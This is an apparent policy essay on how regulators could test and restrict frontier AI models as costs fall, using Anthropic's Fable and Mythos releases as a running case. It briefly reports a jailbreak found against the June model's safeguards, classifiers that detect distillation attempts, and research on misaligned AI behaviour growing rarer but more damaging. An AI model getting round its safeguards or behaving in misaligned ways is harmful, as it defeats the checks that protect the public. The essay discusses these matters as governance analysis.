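*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

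If dangerous research followed the same trend, work that costs $10 million today would cost about $770,000 in a year and $59,000 in two. A project that only a government could afford in 2026 might be within reach of a small criminal group in 2028, even if the best models had not improved.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality, fell by only about half each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more text for each task, which cancelled out the lower price of the text.

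This table applies each estimate to the $10 million project. The last column shows when the cost would reach $75,000, the cut-off in the earlier sample clause about cyberattacks.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to reach $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $770,000 | $59,000 | 1.9 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, upper end | 10-fold | $1 million | $100,000 | 2.1 years |
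| *The Price of Progress*, lower end | 5-fold | $2 million | $400,000 | 3 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | $4.8 million | $2.3 million | 6.7 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | $10 million | $10 million | Never |

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the disagreement. When Zhu dropped benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated price fall moved by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a total of 0.73. A regulator could therefore rely on a set of benchmarks to identify the strongest model and still badly misjudge the price trend.

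Even the right trend for AI prices would apply only to a project's AI costs. If $2 million of the $10 million paid for staff and laboratory work and the rest paid for AI, a 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices would bring the total down to about $2.05 million after two years, instead of $59,000. Code-breaking has few staff or laboratory costs, so its total cost would probably follow AI prices more closely than that of toxin production.

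The best remedy is probably to give every "safe" verdict an expiry date based on the price trend. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Suppose a regulator is worried about groups with $1 million to spend. A $10 million task would come within their budget after about six months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one, so newly reached capabilities need earlier reviews.

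The regulator would have to look for the cheapest model that can do the work, which may come from a different company. Anthropic's list price fell by only 20% between June and November, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens. If the cost of a fixed level of performance followed the trend of falling 13-fold a year, it would drop to about a third of its starting level over the same five months.

### What counts as the same model?

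The system card for the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model (Anthropic (2026)). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered this class of model too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations. A public version became possible mainly because the safeguards changed.

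Safeguards affect some kinds of work much more than others. In June, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports nearly identical November scores for the two versions, Fable 5.2 (74.6%) and Mythos 5.2 (75.3%), on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Safeguards can also reduce performance on unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

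Customers can change a model's performance too. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about testing AI, explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the longer they think, so a bigger budget can raise their scores. Tools also help some models more than others. When Anthropic gave two models a file for keeping notes during a card game, the file improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's.

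A model's speed depends partly on what the customer pays. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If a task takes five hours of the model's time and one hour of a person's, fast mode could cut the total from six hours to three. Whether the model meets a threshold of 2 on task time could then depend on whether the customer used fast mode.

A rule that covers only the model's weights would miss these changes, as well as changes to the model that answers when the safeguards block Fable. In June, Opus 4.8 handled all such requests. By November, most Anthropic applications sent blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, so a user could get better answers to blocked questions even if Fable had stayed the same.

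A regulator could instead define the unit as a whole system, including the weights, tools, computing budget, safeguards and permitted users. Testing every combination would be impractical. Just three sets of tools, three budgets and two levels of safeguards make 18 combinations, and testing them all would cost $324 million in pay, at $18 million for each randomised trial.

Testing the strongest available combination without safeguards would be much cheaper. If that combination falls below the cut-off, the weaker ones should too. If it doesn't, the regulator can test whether the safeguards bring the public version below it. The developer would have to request a new test after specified changes, such as new weights, much better tools, weaker safeguards or a stronger fallback model.

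This depends on testers finding the strongest combination, and someone may build better tools a week later. Safeguards are also difficult to certify. Before the June launch, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls over a reported jailbreak. The bounty's finding and the reported jailbreak could both be accurate, since an attacker may need only a narrow way around the safeguards.

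*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running a benchmark on the newest models has stayed flat or risen, even as the cost of matching an old score has fallen sharply. A regulator should therefore retest with expensive benchmarks only when a quick test shows that a change has made a clear difference.

### A baseline that rises with the models

A model can improve greatly through a series of upgrades that each fall below a threshold. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the benchmark of research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7%, according to Digital Pakistan, and Anthropic reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Suppose a rule required a full trial whenever a model scored at least 30 points higher than its predecessor. The September upgrade to Fable 5.1 gained 27.9 points and the November upgrade to Fable 5.2 gained 22, so neither would require a trial, even though together they gained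 49.9 points.

The same thing happens when the baseline is the best tool on the market. The frontier score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company released a new model every two months and kept pace with that trend, each model would raise the score by about 2.3 points. None of them would meet a cut-off of 10 points above the best existing model, even though capability would rise by 28 points in two years.

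Describing each model by its difference from the last one saves work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the November system card's update on alignment risk a "delta". But a regulator needs someone to keep adding up these deltas.

Risk can rise even while safety scores improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about misaligned behaviour, which may become rarer as models improve but do more harm each time. The same can happen with misuse. If the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards falls from 1% to 0.5%, but each success does three times as much damage, expected damage rises by half.

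The remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the web search and AI models of January 2025 in the sample toxin threshold, so that small gains add up. A fixed baseline could also make later trials cheaper, because the regulator could reuse the results of the teams that worked with the old tools. In the sample trial, that would save $9 million in pay for 300 people.

Reused results become less reliable as laboratories and recruits change, though, and after a few years it may be impossible to recreate the baseline. A company may have shut down its old models. A law could require companies to preserve them for testing, but people who have used AI throughout their studies would still know what they learned from it.

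A second problem with a fixed baseline is that almost every new model will eventually exceed it. Suppose 5% of teams succeed with the tools of January 2025, 25% with the tools already on sale, and 27% with a new model. The new model exceeds the fixed baseline by 22 percentage points, but banning it would reduce the success rate by only 2 points, because teams could still use the tools already on sale.

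The regulator needs both comparisons. The 22-point difference measures how much the danger has grown, and would justify stronger defences or the same limits on every model that offers similar help. Restricting the new model alone would achieve little, because it accounts for only a 2-point difference. If the regulator published only the 2-point difference, each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

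Neither comparison replaces checking what is happening in the world. An Epoch AI data note, linked in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), describes cyber incidents as flat since Fable 5's release. That is some evidence against a sudden jump in attacks, but it covers only a few months, Fable's safeguards may have helped keep attacks down, and victims may take a long time to discover a break-in.

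### When cheaper models catch up

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can remove the safeguards and train the model further. Restrictions on the leading models therefore delay access to their capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the downloadable models are.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It compared them on general measures, such as science questions and users' preferences, so the lag for a particular kind of weapons work could be shorter or longer.

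Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of measure can determine whether cheaper models ever catch up. They imagine a leading company whose effective training computation grows by a factor of b each year, and a developer with a fixed budget whose effective computation grows by a smaller factor, a, because of better chips and methods. If both start at C and P is the measure of performance, the gap after t years is

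P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC).

If P has a maximum, such as a test score of 100%, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If P rises with the logarithm of computation, the gap is t(log b − log a), which grows every year.

The same two models can fit both descriptions. Suppose a leading model completes 99.9% of the steps in some procedure correctly and a cheap model completes 99%. Their scores differ by less than one percentage point. But if the procedure has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the leading model succeeds about 90% of the time and the cheap one about 37%.

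This suggests different policies for different dangers. There is probably a rough limit to how much a model can help someone make a known toxin, because once a model can guide a beginner through the whole process, a better model adds little. A regulator should expect that help to spread. Help with AI research may have no such limit, in which case the most dangerous capability would stay with the few companies that can afford the most computation, and a regulator could concentrate on them.

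#### The dispute over distillation

Distillation (training one model on another's answers) can shorten the delay. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

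Both descriptions can be accurate. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. It is harder to say how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two are right, stopping distillation would slow the spread of capabilities but not prevent it.

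Anthropic's June safeguards included a separate AI system, called a classifier, that looks for attempts to distil Fable and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. This should make copying slower and more expensive. But a developer can spread its requests across many accounts, and a large set of difficult programming questions may look much the same whether the customer wants working software or training data.

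The best remedy for open weights is to test before publication, with the model's safeguards removed and after some further training, because publication is the last decision anyone can enforce. American rules of this kind wouldn't bind a Chinese developer. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if capabilities spread widely, regulation may need compliance from many developers or enforcement through the hardware, which would take new technology and a lot of political will.

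Defenders should therefore plan around the delay. If a restricted model from June 2026 has a downloadable equivalent in June 2027, a hospital system that starts securing its computers in June 2026 and needs 18 months will finish six months late. Slowing distillation enough to delay the equivalent by three months would halve that gap, and so would securing the computers three months sooner.

### Attackers, defenders and students ask similar questions

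A hospital's security team, a student and a criminal may all ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code and show that it can be exploited. The security team needs the demonstration to decide what to fix first. A classifier can't reliably tell them apart from the request alone.

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

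That caution would have denied researchers who had only Fable 5 much of the help that Mythos 5 could give. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers did parts of drug design about ten times as fast with Mythos 5, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially.

False alarms will outnumber real attacks even with a good classifier, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier stops every malicious session and 5% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 5,000 harmless sessions for each malicious one.

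#### Access by verified user

The best remedy is to consider who the user is as well as what the user wants. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Access can also be limited to a field. Anthropic planned for its June biology programme to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards, so a gene-therapy laboratory would get no extra help with hacking.

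Verification has gaps. An independent researcher or a student may have no institution to vouch for them, an employee can misuse a legitimate account, and a hostile intelligence service can set up a company that looks respectable. Checking people's identities also doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

Keeping records of what verified users do can reduce these risks. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It is also developing automated monitoring that would run on data stored by the customer, which may suit a hospital or drug company that doesn't want to share confidential work.

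People without verified access still get substantial help. CyberScoop pointed out that if Opus 4.8 answered every cybersecurity question put to Fable 5, users would still have impressive, though not unique, dual-use capabilities. This is good for students, but a regulator therefore has to test the fallback model too.

### Would it be better to regulate the company?

If a rule names a specific model, people may argue over when an upgrade becomes a new model. The rule can also leave out an equally capable model from the same company. In September, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. A rule that named only that model would have missed Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work. On one of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%.

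Rules for companies avoid this problem by placing duties on the developer. Under such rules, Anthropic would have to secure its weights, monitor its research, test its strongest system and report dangerous results, whatever it called its models. The FRONTIER Act's tiers already work partly this way, though they still use training computation and revenue to decide which companies they cover.

The main advantage of these duties for accelerated research is that they would cover unreleased models. During Anthropic's pause in general releases, for example, a test triggered by a release announcement might not begin for months, but the company would still have to report every quarter on its strongest internal model.

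But company rules would miss a small firm that improves a downloaded model, or a criminal group that runs one on rented computers. They could also burden a large company over harmless products. A regulator would still need a capability or impact threshold to decide what a company may sell and to whom, so company rules work better as a basis for inspections than as a replacement for tests.

### How the remedies would have applied to Fable and Mythos

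The table applies each remedy to the June release and the November upgrade, as if a regulator had adopted it before June.

| Remedy | June release | November upgrade | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Compare the model with the tools of January 2025 | Make the same comparison, so the gains add up | Old tools become hard to recreate |
| Review every six months | First review due on 9 December | Review comes a month after release | Customers get two upgrades before any review |
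| Retest after changes | Test the model and its safeguards | Repeat the quick tests, having also done so in September | No time for a full trial between upgrades |
| Rules for companies | Report on the model before release | Same duties, including for unreleased successors | Small developers and downloaded copies |
| Access by verified user | Mythos 5 for selected defenders, Fable 5 for the public | More organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Relies on Fable's safeguards |

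Retesting would have caught the upgrades soonest. Anthropic released the September version 12 weeks after the June one, and the November version about 10 weeks after that. The screening and expert review in the sample protocol take 8 weeks, so with enough staff, testers could have finished both for each version before the next arrived, but not the six-month trial.

If testers found in February that Mythos 5 exceeded the toxin threshold, that result would still be useful, since Mythos 5.2 is stronger. If they found that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold, they couldn't assume the same of Mythos 5.2, but they could compare the two models on the steps that had stopped most of the teams. The February result could remain in use for a while if the new model still failed at those steps.

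Waiting for the tests would also have delayed useful models. If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5.2 on 9 November and held it back for eight weeks, customers would have received it on 4 January. If the sample protocol's interim limits were extended to those eight weeks, the company could release the model immediately and restrict only the risky functions to vetted customers. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is already close to this, but it works only while Fable's safeguards hold.

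Scheduled reviews can catch changes outside the model that retesting would miss, although they look like the weakest remedy in the table. A developer's changes can trigger a new test when a model becomes more dangerous, but nothing triggers one when hospitals finish installing their fixes or the same help becomes free to download. Without a review date, a restriction imposed in June could remain in force long after it had stopped protecting anyone.
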